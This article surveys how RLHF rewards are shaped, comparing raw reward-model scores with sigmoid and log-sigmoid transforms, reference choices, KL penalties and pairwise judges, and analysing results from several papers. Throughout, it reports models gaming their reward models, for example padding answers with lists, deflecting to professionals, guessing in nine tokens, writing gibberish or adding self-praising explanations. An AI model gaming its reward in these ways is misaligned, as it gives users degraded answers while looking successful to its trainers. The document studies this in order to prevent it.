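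Wang and colleagues find signs of both. They took pairs of models with roughly equal KL divergence and plotted the training reward model's scores for their responses, after subtracting the SFT model's median score on each prompt. The log-sigmoid model had fewer very low scores, which means that training neglected fewer prompts. It also had fewer very high scores, but this is harder to interpret because any reward that flattens at the top would have the same effect. So they also grouped the responses by the training reward model's score and checked each group's T5-XXL scores. The raw-reward model's highest scores were too high compared with T5-XXL's, and the log-sigmoid reduced the discrepancy, most of all among the highest-scoring responses.

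They also counted how often the models used two known shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to format their answers as lists, and models trained on the raw harmlessness reward tended to tell users to consult a professional. To detect the second habit, they looked for dominant topics in the raw-reward model's responses and collected seven words from the main one, including "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". Both shortcuts were much rarer under the log-sigmoid. But researchers had first noticed both in models trained on raw rewards, so the counts would not reveal a shortcut that only the log-sigmoid models had picked up.

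No people judged the outputs, and the evaluators were not fully independent of the training setup. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data and with the same loss as the training reward model, so if the labellers overrated lists, both models probably overrate them too. It counted a response as a helpfulness win above the 85th percentile, which is also where the log-sigmoid reward bends. That should favour the log-sigmoid reward, which concentrates on getting responses past that threshold. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge used no percentile, so the shared threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

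### Several goals at once

By the same argument, if a response should be both helpful and harmless, the natural reward is the log-probability that it is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on the two properties are independent. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add, so developers can sum the log-sigmoid rewards. Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The odds multiply to 81 to 1 for each response, so a sum of raw scores treats them as equal. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the log-sigmoid sum raises the likelihood of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8. In their experiments, the log-sigmoid sum produced more responses above the SFT median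 on both properties than the best weighted sum of raw scores. It also did so when they drew up to 191 responses from the SFT model and returned the one with the highest combined reward. That gain must come from how the rewards combine, because with a single goal the log-sigmoid transformation could not have changed which response scored highest.

### Later tests

Fu and colleagues have since used the log-sigmoid reward to train another model on another dataset, where it did not prevent reward hacking.

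Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the two halves of their bent reward separately. The variant closest in shape to a log-sigmoid keeps the original slope below the threshold and flattens above it. The judge preferred the model trained on this variant to the one trained on the plain sum of rewards only 27% of the time on helpfulness, counting ties as half, because the variant's model had started to dodge questions. Doubling the penalty below the threshold without flattening the top gave 59% on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness. Making both changes gave 52% and 61%. In this experiment, the steeper penalty for bad responses mattered more than the flattening. However, they bent only one of their two rewards. They also used a single KL strength, so the models may have moved different distances from the starting policy.

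*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a small pilot that supports using the logarithm. The reward was based on the estimated probability that a model's response is indistinguishable from a teacher model's. The pilot compared four versions of this reward under GRPO: the probability, its logarithm, its log-odds and a yes-or-no verdict. The log-odds correspond to the centred reward, since a sigmoid turns them into the probability. The logarithm raised accuracy most on both test sets, by 21.0 points on school mathematics and 5.7 on programming. However, each version had only one training run and about 300 test items per subject, and the model was rewarded for resembling a teacher, which is a different aim from pleasing a labeller.

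The later evidence on sums over several goals is mixed. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to modify molecules to meet several requirements at once. Replacing the arithmetic mean of the property scores with their geometric mean raised one of its measures, SOR, from 24.2% to 39.7%, and also passing each score through a sigmoid before averaging raised it to 48.9%. A geometric mean of sigmoids ranks outputs in the same order as a sum of log-sigmoids, although the gaps between the rewards differ.

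In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), Li, Woo and colleagues found a case where adding rewards fails badly. They rewarded Qwen3 models for correct answers to mathematics problems and, separately, for answers shorter than 200 tokens. When they added the two rewards, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to guess in about nine tokens. It solved 22% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when they rewarded correctness alone.

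Log-sigmoids would not have helped. Each reward here is either 0 or 1, so its log-sigmoid also takes two values. If both rewards use the same reference value, the sum of log-sigmoids is the plain sum on a different scale, and GRPO's normalisation removes the scale. Even rewarding only answers that were both correct and short left the model at 22%. The derivation describes the optimal distribution, and a model that can't yet write short correct solutions may settle on a different one long before reaching it. Reward models give graded scores, so a sum of log-sigmoids over helpfulness and harmlessness need not collapse in this way.

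### How much rests on the chosen reference

The theorem requires a choice of reference, and that choice can move the result almost anywhere between no training and training on the raw score. For the earlier outputs scoring 7 and 5, with β = 1 and a reference at 5, the log-sigmoid multiplies the better output's relative likelihood by 1.8. With a reference at −5, both outputs are almost certain to win, and the factor is 1.00004. With a reference at 15, both are almost certain to lose, and the factor is 7.39, the same as for the raw score. The derivation therefore leads to the raw reward when the standard is so high that the model is unlikely to write anything that counts as good, so it does not prove the raw reward wrong.

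Wang and colleagues also describe "good" in two ways. In their introduction, a response is good if its score exceeds the reference value. In the derivation, it is good if a labeller would prefer it to the reference. Under the first description, P(good | x, y) is either 0 or 1, so the target policy would discard every response below the reference and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The second description produces the smooth curve, where a response exactly as good as the reference counts as good half the time. That curve models noise in labellers' choices, and the derivation uses it to measure how much a response is worth.

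The weak penalties in the experiments make the idea even harder to accept. At the weakest penalty, where 1/β is near 49, a response has to win 49 independent comparisons with the reference. A response that wins 90% of single comparisons would do this about 0.6% of the time, and one that wins 99% would do it about 61% of the time. The target is therefore closer to responses that almost never lose than to the starting policy's good responses.

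In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) find that the measures of a model that respect both the preferences in the data and how often each prompt and response occurs are averages of h(win probability) against some chosen opponent, where h is any increasing function. The logarithm is one choice of h. The log-odds give the raw reward, up to a constant, and leaving the probability unchanged gives the ordinary win rate. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every h leads to the same optimal policy, whatever the opponent.

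The logarithm therefore follows from combining the KL penalty with the aim of getting the starting policy conditioned on "good", not from preference data alone. A developer who wanted the highest average win rate for the same penalty would train on the win probability itself. Zhang and Ranganath also found that how well training optimised its objective predicted performance better than choices that change the objective's solution did, so the choice of h may matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

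### If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

The derivation up to u = log P(good | x, y) does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the target is still meaningful if labellers' choices don't follow that model. In that case, however, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is no longer the probability of beating the reference.

The Bradley–Terry model makes strong predictions about comparisons nobody has collected. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The model then implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778. If the actual probability is 0.6, which can easily happen when labellers have different tastes, a reward model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons cannot match all three probabilities. Its best fit gives A a 0.67 probability of beating C and B a 0.63 probability of beating C.

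When C is the reference, labellers prefer B to C more often than they prefer A to C, so the policy conditioned on "good" should favour B. But the log-sigmoid of the fitted scores is higher for A. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the intended policy would produce B 4.7 times as often as A, but the trained policy would produce A about 1.6 times as often as B.

The fitted scores rank A first because A has the higher average chance of winning across all its comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the best-fitting scores always rank responses by their average chance of winning when the compared pairs are drawn uniformly and choices depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who the labeller is. But the log-sigmoid reward requires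 the chance of beating one specific response, the reference. A developer could estimate that chance directly by collecting comparisons with the reference or training a model to predict their outcome. The logarithm of the estimate would still be the right reward for Wang and colleagues' target.

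## The view that the reward should be the probability of beating the reference

A developer who wants a model to beat the reference response as often as possible can leave out the logarithm and use the win probability as the reward. No policy equally close to the starting policy wins more often on average than the KL-penalised optimum, because one that did would score higher on the objective.

According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Azar and colleagues defined a general objective that covers this case. It applies a chosen function to the win probability, as Zhang and Ranganath's family of measures does, and then subtracts a KL penalty. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues with stressing that the reward should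 be bounded.

Fu and colleagues arrived at the same reward while looking for a way to stop reward hacking. They call it Preference as Reward and compute it from a Bradley–Terry reward model. By default they average it over ten SFT responses, although a single response worked about as well.

### Where the sigmoid pushes hardest

The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid both flatten when an output scores far above the reference, but they behave differently when it scores below. The table gives the slope of each reward, which is how much the reward rises for a small rise in the score. The raw score has a slope of 1 everywhere.

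| Centred reward | Win probability | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of log-sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The sigmoid's slope is the log-sigmoid's slope multiplied by the win probability. The two slopes are therefore nearly equal when an output almost always wins, but the sigmoid's slope is close to zero when the output almost always loses.

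Policy-gradient training learns from differences between the rewards of sampled responses, and the slope of the reward function affects the size of those differences. If the policy writes two responses to a prompt with centred rewards of −5 and −4, their log-sigmoid rewards differ by 0.99, but their sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.011. For centred rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, the differences are 0.50 and 0.24. The sigmoid saturates at both ends, so training on it can learn little from a prompt where every response is bad.

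Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Raising the win probability from 0.05 to 0.10 on one prompt adds as much to the average win rate as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 on another, and the sigmoid reward rises by 0.05 in both cases. The log-sigmoid reward rises by 0.69 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. A developer who worries most about the worst responses, such as harmful ones, has a reason to prefer the log-sigmoid. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that penalizing bad responses more steeply helped more than flattening the reward for good ones, which also supports that choice.

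When the references come from the SFT model, few prompts start in the lower flat region of the sigmoid. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, so by symmetry its average win probability is 0.5 on every prompt, hard or easy. Fu and colleagues point out that the centred reward then starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. A much stronger reference would remove this advantage.

### The cap on reweighting

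Sigmoid rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses to the same prompt never differ by more than 1. By the formula for the optimal policy, training can multiply their relative likelihood by at most exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. If two responses have centred rewards of 2 and −2 and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the likelihood of the better response relative to the worse one by 2.1 under the sigmoid, 7.4 under the log-sigmoid and 55 under the raw score.

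The KL divergence of the optimal policy also has an upper limit. The starting policy has a KL divergence of zero and an average win probability of 0.5 against its own responses, so its objective value is 0.5. The optimal policy must do at least as well, and its average win probability can't exceed 1, so its KL penalty is at most 0.5. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 0.5/β.

Neither cap restricts much in Fu and colleagues' main experiment, because β is 0.005. The largest possible reweighting is exp(200), or about 7 × 10^86, and the KL divergence could reach 100. Wang and colleagues already found shortcuts at a KL divergence of about 14 in a model trained on raw harmlessness scores.

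The sigmoid's flat top still makes a difference at this β. If an ordinary good response has a centred reward of 4 and a response that exploits the reward model gets 12, the optimal policy under the raw score multiplies the exploit's likelihood relative to the ordinary response by exp(1,600). Under the sigmoid the factor is about 36, so an exploit that the starting policy would almost never write stays rare. A log-sigmoid with the same reference gives a factor of about 38, so it offers nearly the same protection against this kind of hacking, at least at the optimum.

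### The argument for a bounded reward

Fu and colleagues propose that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

The argument for the first principle concerns the critic, which PPO trains to minimise the squared error between its prediction and the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come. Very large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic fits them less well. Its errors then affect the credit PPO gives each token, which can lead to overly aggressive updates. In the paper's experiments, the critic's loss was less stable with raw scores than with the sigmoid.

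Part of this argument doesn't fit their own implementation of PPO, which normalises the credit within each batch before updating the policy. This removes the overall scale of the rewards, so large rewards can't cause large updates just by being large. Large rewards could still do harm by making the critic's predictions wrong.

The paper also offers a theorem. If every per-token reward, including the KL penalty, lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most

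1/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount. In the main experiment γ is 0.999, so the bound is one million. Raw scores with a standard deviation of 10 would have a variance of only 100, so training on raw scores would easily meet the bound as well. A simpler argument gives a far tighter limit. Leaving out the KL penalty, the only reward arrives at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, and no quantity confined to that range can have a variance above 0.25. The theorem explains little of the difference between the runs, and it would hold equally for any other reward confined to the same range.

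The experimental support for the first principle comes from PPO runs on raw scores. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but raised the win rate against the SFT model, and capping the score at a fixed value, such as 5, had a similar effect. Only the capping result is evidence for bounding the reward. A stronger KL penalty doesn't bound the reward, so the result with β supports restraining the policy in general.

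For the second principle, Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped functions, with and without centring. The centred versions won more often. The most informative function was a sigmoid three times as steep as the ordinary one, with its midpoint moved to a centred reward of 3. Its slope at zero, where training starts, is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary sigmoid. With this function, win rates were lower early in training, and reward hacking followed later. The function is bounded, so a bound alone is not enough to prevent hacking, and where the curve bends also matters.

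### The comparison on UltraFeedback

The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback Binarized, a public dataset of preference pairs. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses for two epochs (passes through the data). They trained a reward model on the pairs for one epoch, and it matched about 70% of the test labels. They then ran PPO for one epoch with each version of the reward.

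The table shows the results for the final checkpoints. The win rate is the length-controlled one from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. It estimates how often a judge, here the language model DeepSeek-V3, prefers the trained model to the SFT model after removing the effect of length. "Standardised" scores had the running mean subtracted and were then divided by the running standard deviation. "Clipped" scores were limited to within one running standard deviation of the running mean. "Min-max" scores were rescaled so that the lowest score seen so far became 0 and the highest became 1.

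| Reward | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that the model's responses had become useless. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, one model trained on raw scores strung together technical and aerospace terms that meant almost nothing. Another, from a later experiment, was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

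Fu and colleagues also tried three methods that change the reward model instead of transforming its score. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. The other two, a regularised reward model and one that separates quality from length, both had win rates of 0.0%.

Clipping limits the reward to a range at any given moment, but it did no better than the raw score, probably because the range moves. As the policy learns to get higher scores, the running mean rises and raises the ceiling, so the policy can always get more reward. The fixed ceiling of 5 avoids this problem. The sigmoid also avoids it, because the references' scores don't change during training.

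The min-max result fits the second principle less well. Min-max rescaling is linear, so it doesn't level off, and it uses no reference response, yet it came within 4 points of the sigmoid. The paper gives no error bars for either figure, so even that gap may be partly chance. The sigmoid's advantage was clearer when Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch. The win rates of the min-max model and the model trained with averaged reward models fell, while the sigmoid model's stayed high.

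#### The same β is not the same penalty

Min-max rescaling may work because it strengthens the KL penalty. If the scores range over 20 points, rescaling divides every difference between them by 20. Rescaled scores with β = 0.005 then have the same optimal policy as raw scores with β = 0.1, the value at which Fu and colleagues found that raw scores did better.

The sigmoid has a similar effect. Its slope is at most 0.25, so near the reference it acts like the raw score with β = 0.02, and further up like the raw score with a still larger β. The main table therefore compares a strongly restrained policy with an almost unrestrained one. Fu and colleagues don't report how far each policy moved from the starting policy, so some of the sigmoid's large lead over the raw score could come from a penalty that was too weak for raw scores. Comparing each reward at its own best β, or at equal KL divergence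 as Wang and colleagues did, would show how much of the lead comes from the weak penalty.

### Why the log-sigmoid did worse than in its original tests

Wang and colleagues found that log-sigmoid models beat raw-reward models at every KL divergence they tried. Fu and colleagues also found that the log-sigmoid did far better than the raw score. The two papers conflict because in Fu and colleagues' experiment the log-sigmoid model's win rate fell during training while its reward-model score kept rising, and it ended slightly behind the SFT model.

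This is partly due to how they measured the win rate. Without the correction for length, the log-sigmoid model beat the SFT model 53.8% of the time, and it also scored higher on MT-Bench. Its responses were about 70% longer than the SFT model's. Wang and colleagues did not correct for length, so some of the gain they reported might also have disappeared if they had.

Fu and colleagues also used a much weaker KL penalty. Their β of 0.005 is a quarter of the lowest value that Wang and colleagues used for the log-sigmoid on helpfulness, so we can't tell from Wang and colleagues' results how the log-sigmoid behaves with a penalty this weak.

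The two rewards in the UltraFeedback comparison also had different references. For the sigmoid, Fu and colleagues used ten actual SFT responses. For the log-sigmoid, they followed Wang and colleagues and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores. With a higher reference, the reward flattens out at a higher score. In the earlier example, the good response and the exploit scored 4 and 12 points above a typical SFT response. If the 85th percentile is 2 points above a typical response and β = 0.005, the log-sigmoid multiplies the exploit's relative likelihood by about 100 billion instead of 38. The sigmoid would multiply it by about 22 billion with the same reference, so the level of the reference matters much more here than the logarithm. The poor result for the shifted sigmoid fits this explanation, since moving the midpoint up by 3 points is like choosing a reference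 that scores 3 points higher.

Another possible explanation is that the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. An output 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20 under the log-sigmoid and almost exactly 0 under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any response over a length limit before they transform it, so very low scores may well have occurred. If extreme rewards do disrupt the critic's training, the log-sigmoid limits only the high ones.

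The models and the training data also differed, so the 23-point gap between the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid can't be attributed to the logarithm. A log-sigmoid run with the same ten references as the sigmoid would have been a much better test.

### An independent comparison of the three shapes

Zhang and Ranganath ran a comparison that avoids some of these problems. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open research model, with PPO on the raw score, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, each at four values of β. For both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, they sampled one reference response from the starting policy each time. They used one model as an oracle to relabel all the preference data and judge the final win rates. The table shows the win rates (%) over the starting policy with rewards computed from a Bradley–Terry reward model.

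| Dataset | Reward | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Raw score | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| Anthropic | Sigmoid | 65.7 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 51.7 |
| Anthropic | Log-sigmoid | 35.4 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 49.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Raw score | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Sigmoid | 62.0 | 52.0 | 54.3 | 50.4 |
| OpenAssistant | Log-sigmoid | 63.1 | 62.8 | 60.9 | 54.6 |

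No reward was best in every case. The log-sigmoid did worst on Anthropic's conversations, and the sigmoid did worst on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations. At β = 1 the sigmoid barely improved on the starting policy, as expected given the cap of 2.7 on reweighting.

The raw score did well even at β = 0.001, a weaker penalty than the one at which it failed badly for Fu and colleagues. The reward model may be the reason. Here it agreed with the oracle on 81% to 83% of pairs, compared with 70% in the UltraFeedback experiment, and the same oracle supplied its labels and judged the results, so the policy had fewer errors to exploit. If so, a bounded reward would be most useful when the reward model is poor.

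The log-sigmoid's results on Anthropic's conversations are too low to represent its target policy fairly. If the reward model is accurate, favouring higher scores can't push the win rate below 50%, so a win rate of 34% means that training went wrong. The randomly sampled references may have contributed by adding noise to the reward. An output scoring 5 gets a log-sigmoid reward of −0.3 against a reference scoring 4 and −5.0 against one scoring 10, while its sigmoid reward falls only from 0.73 to 0.01. The raw-score runs didn't have this noise because Zhang and Ranganath used no reference in them.

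Win rates also varied for no obvious reason. On Anthropic's conversations, with preference probabilities from a model that reads both responses, training on the log-odds of those probabilities gave win rates of 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% as β rose. Across all their settings, Zhang and Ranganath found no statistically significant difference between any two of the three shapes. With this much variation, they could have detected only a large and consistent difference.

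### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. Besides PPO, they used GRPO and advantage actor–critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO that has a critic but does not clip its policy updates. They also trained each model with DPO. The judge was GPT-5-nano, and win rates are again against the SFT model.

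| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines after about 10,000 steps; sigmoid keeps improving and beats DPO | Raw falls to 0.40; sigmoid near 0.74 | Both stable; DPO slightly lower |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to zero; sigmoid stable | Raw falls from about 0.5 to zero; sigmoid improves modestly | Both decline slightly late on; DPO best |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses; sigmoid stays above 0.6 | Both stable, both below DPO | Raw falls from 0.68 to 0.52; sigmoid ends near 0.62, DPO near 0.74 |
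| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both improve little; DPO about 0.77 | Raw 0.84; sigmoid 0.81 |

The runs failed in two ways, through reward hacking and through breakdowns in training. In reward hacking, the reward model's score rises while the win rate falls. This happened to Gemma2-2B under A2C between about 15,000 and 17,000 steps, when the raw score rose from 4.5 to 5.5. Over the next 4,000 steps the score dropped to 1.7. This second failure was a breakdown in training, since the policy was losing the reward it was trained on and so was no longer exploiting the reward model. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B went through the same sequence under PPO. The sigmoid prevented these breakdowns, so some of its benefit is better described as stability than as resistance to hacking.

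On Qwen3-4B-Base the sigmoid made little difference, and under GRPO it did slightly worse. The gap between 0.84 and 0.81 is about eight of the 256 test prompts and could easily be chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's earlier training in reasoning makes it less sensitive to the form of the reward.

They take the smaller effect under GRPO as support for their theory about the critic, since GRPO has none. But two other differences from PPO could each explain the result. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undoes most of the sigmoid's flattening when the group's scores are close together. For example, three responses with centred rewards of 3, 4 and 5 get normalised rewards of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from the raw score, and −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01 from the sigmoid. Their GRPO also applies the KL penalty after this step, so, unlike under PPO, smaller rewards don't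 make the penalty relatively stronger.

The Llama3.1-8B results directly conflict with the theory. With raw scores, training was stable under A2C, which has a critic, but the model hacked the reward under GRPO, which doesn't have one. The sigmoid reduced the hacking under GRPO but didn't stop it, and the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell.

DPO matched or beat the sigmoid in several of these comparisons. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is already simple and effective on preference data of this kind. They tested only on dialogue and leave reasoning tasks to future work.

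To check the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the authors compared 200 responses from the Gemma2-2B sigmoid run with reference responses. They put the trained model's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, and each agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the individual pairs. This supports the win rates for the sigmoid model but doesn't test the comparison with raw scores, because the sample contained no responses from models trained on them.

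### Peak performance and when to stop

Fu and colleagues state that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on peak performance, which they measure by the win rate of the best checkpoint. The 70.8% and 0.1% in the main comparison don't measure peak performance, because they come from the end of the epoch. By then the raw-score model had collapsed, but it had produced a much better checkpoint earlier in the run.

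The sigmoid makes a good checkpoint easier to find. With it, the reward levels off while the win rate is still high, and the win rate stays high for some time afterwards, so a developer can stop at the plateau without running outside evaluations. Raw scores keep rising as the responses get worse, so their curve doesn't show when to stop. Stopping at the plateau also makes sense because, above about 0.8, the reward model's win probabilities no longer track the judge's verdicts well.

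A team that measures win rates throughout training and keeps the best checkpoint would therefore gain little from switching to the sigmoid. The gain is much larger for a team that can monitor only the reward curve or has to choose the length of training in advance.

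## The view that a judge should compare the output with the reference directly

The win probabilities discussed so far come from separate scores for the output and the reference. A developer can instead show a judge model the prompt, the output and the reference together, ask which response is better, and train on the answer. Labellers also see both responses when they choose between them. This method produces no separate scores, so there is no per-prompt offset to remove, and the judge's preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

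### How a preference becomes a reward

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's Pairwise-RL, which asks a judge whether one response is better than another, yes or no. The probability the judge assigns to "yes" is used as its preference. Xu, Zuo and colleagues trained the judge on about 262,000 comparisons labelled by people.

Judges often favour a response because of its place in the prompt. When Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of texts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both orders for *Writing-Zero*, it gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. Pairwise-RL therefore asks about each pair twice and averages the answers:

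reward = ½ · [P(yes, the output is better than the reference) + P(no, the reference is not better than the output)].

If the output and the reference are identical, both questions contain the same text and the reward is exactly 0.5. Otherwise, averaging reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the output with probability 0.88, and the bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The judge's answers in the two orders are then 0.95 and 0.73, which average 0.84 rather than 0.88.

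Direct comparison takes more compute than scoring. With 16 outputs and a stored reference score, a reward model makes 16 calls per prompt. A judge that compares each output with the reference in both orders makes 32 calls, each covering two responses, and with four references it makes 128. Many judges also write out their reasoning before they answer. *IRPM* (2026) trains a judge on pairs but has it score single responses to avoid this extra compute during reinforcement learning.

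Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) halve the number of judge calls in *Writing-RL* by always putting the output second. Since judges tend to favour the first response, this makes it harder for the output to win. If the bias is the same for every output, it has the same effect as a slightly stronger reference and doesn't favour one output over another. With this arrangement, the judge cost about $54 per training run.

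### Are direct comparisons more accurate?

A judge that sees both texts can check a claim in one against the other, or notice that they differ only in tone. Xu, Zuo and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the human label on 69.5% of internal test pairs, compared with 65.8% for a reward model that scored responses separately. On prompts from outside the training distribution, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%. On RewardBench, an easier public test, the two did about equally well.

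They also trained a model to score single responses so that the differences between its scores matched the judge's preferences. This model was less accurate than the judge, which they attribute to it scoring each response without seeing the other. Training PPO's critic on these scores gave worse results than letting the critic read the reference, with reasoning at 36.8 instead of 39.5 and coding at 15.8 instead of 18.9. The reference doesn't depend on the sampled output, so a critic that reads it meets the condition for a baseline that cancels on average. This addresses their worry that such a critic would bias training because the policy can't see the reference.

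Jia and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy. On their two tests of Chinese writing, their judge picked the preferred text 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, while their reward model, which scores each text separately, did so 64.7% and 62.8% of the time. These results show that a direct judge isn't automatically more accurate, but they are hardly a fair test of the two designs, because the judge was trained on only about 10,000 pairs and the reward model on 200,000.

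### Results with a stored reference

Xu, Zuo and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO and with Pairwise-RL. The references were the best of several responses from the SFT model. Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on their internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. On public benchmarks, it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench (reasoning), 3.0 on GPQA (science questions) and 2.4 on IFEval (following instructions), but lost 1.5 on LiveCodeBench (programming). The paper reports no error bars.

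Lei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts, using references from a stronger model. A judge compared each output with the reference, and the reward was 1 if the output won, 0.5 if it tied and 0 if it lost. The trained model scored 86.98 on WritingBench, compared with 84.50 when the judge graded each output alone and 83.71 before reinforcement learning. The standard deviations were at most 0.23, but they come from repeated evaluations, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

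*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes the same kind of reward in a large commercial model. For open-ended tasks, a judge compares the output with a reference answer and scores it −1 if it is worse, 0 if it is similar and 1 if it is better.

### A reference from the same group

Jia and colleagues' algorithm has the policy write 16 responses to a prompt and picks one at random as a temporary reference, so it doesn't store references. The judge compares every response with the reference by writing out criteria and a critique, then scoring both texts from 0 to 10. A response gets +1 if it outscores the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. Jia and colleagues had considered reusing the best response from an earlier round, but the policy soon wrote better ones.

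Over many draws of the reference, a response's average reward is

2 · (share of the current policy's responses that it beats) − 1.

This closely resembles the quantile reward, but uses the current policy instead of the starting policy. Jia and colleagues say that the rewards average zero over all responses, so they need no further normalisation. The average is zero only with a single vote and no ties. With two independent votes, a response wins both against an evenly matched one only 25% of the time, which gives an average reward of −0.5. This shift probably does little harm, since a constant cancels from the gradient on average.

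They trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way, without fine-tuning it first, and compared it with the same model trained by GRPO on separate scores. An in-house evaluator rated the first model 3.84 and the second 2.83. The model trained on scores had come to produce gibberish, although it still scored higher on WritingBench. It also added long explanations of how well it had met the request, which averaged 417 units of length, compared with 58 for the other model.

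When both methods started from a fine-tuned model, the difference was much smaller (3.93 against 3.69). People preferred the model trained on comparisons in 28 cases and the one trained on scores in 18, with 120 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

A likely explanation for these gains is that the reward is capped, as it is with the sigmoid, since a win earns +1 however large the margin is. Greater accuracy can't explain the gains, because the judge was less accurate than the reward model.

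*Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this explanation on image generation. Training directly on the scores of single images made the pictures drift towards a dark style. Training on win rates, calculated by comparing the same scores for every pair of images in a group, greatly reduced the drift. No judge saw two images together in that run, so the benefit came from comparing the scores. The main experiments on text don't include such a control. It would use the same references but pass the difference between two separate scores through a sigmoid, which would show how much the judge gains from reading the responses together.

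### When every output gets the same verdict

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, so a prompt provides no learning signal if every output wins or every output loses. If each output wins independently with probability p, all G outputs in a group get the same verdict with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Win probability of each output | Groups of 8 with identical verdicts | Groups of 16 with identical verdicts |
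| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The percentages are the same for losing probabilities, so a reference that is far too strong wastes as many groups as one that is far too weak. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 750 prompts. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. A weaker policy trained against o3's answers would probably lose with every output on many of those prompts.

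Drawing the reference from the group helps, but a random draw can still pick the best or worst response. Jia and colleagues drop prompts whose verdicts are too lopsided. With 16 responses, they keep only groups with 4 to 12 wins. If the judge were perfectly consistent, the reference would be equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks, and 7 of them would lead to a dropped prompt, wasting 44% of the groups. A noisier judge would waste fewer because its verdicts are more mixed.

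The judge's probability can preserve differences that a win-or-lose verdict loses. *RRC* (2026) describes a set-up in which the reference is the current policy's greedy response, as in ReMax, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the output to this reference. Outputs with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 both win, but their rewards differ. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn this gap of 0.02 into a strong training signal even if it is only noise.

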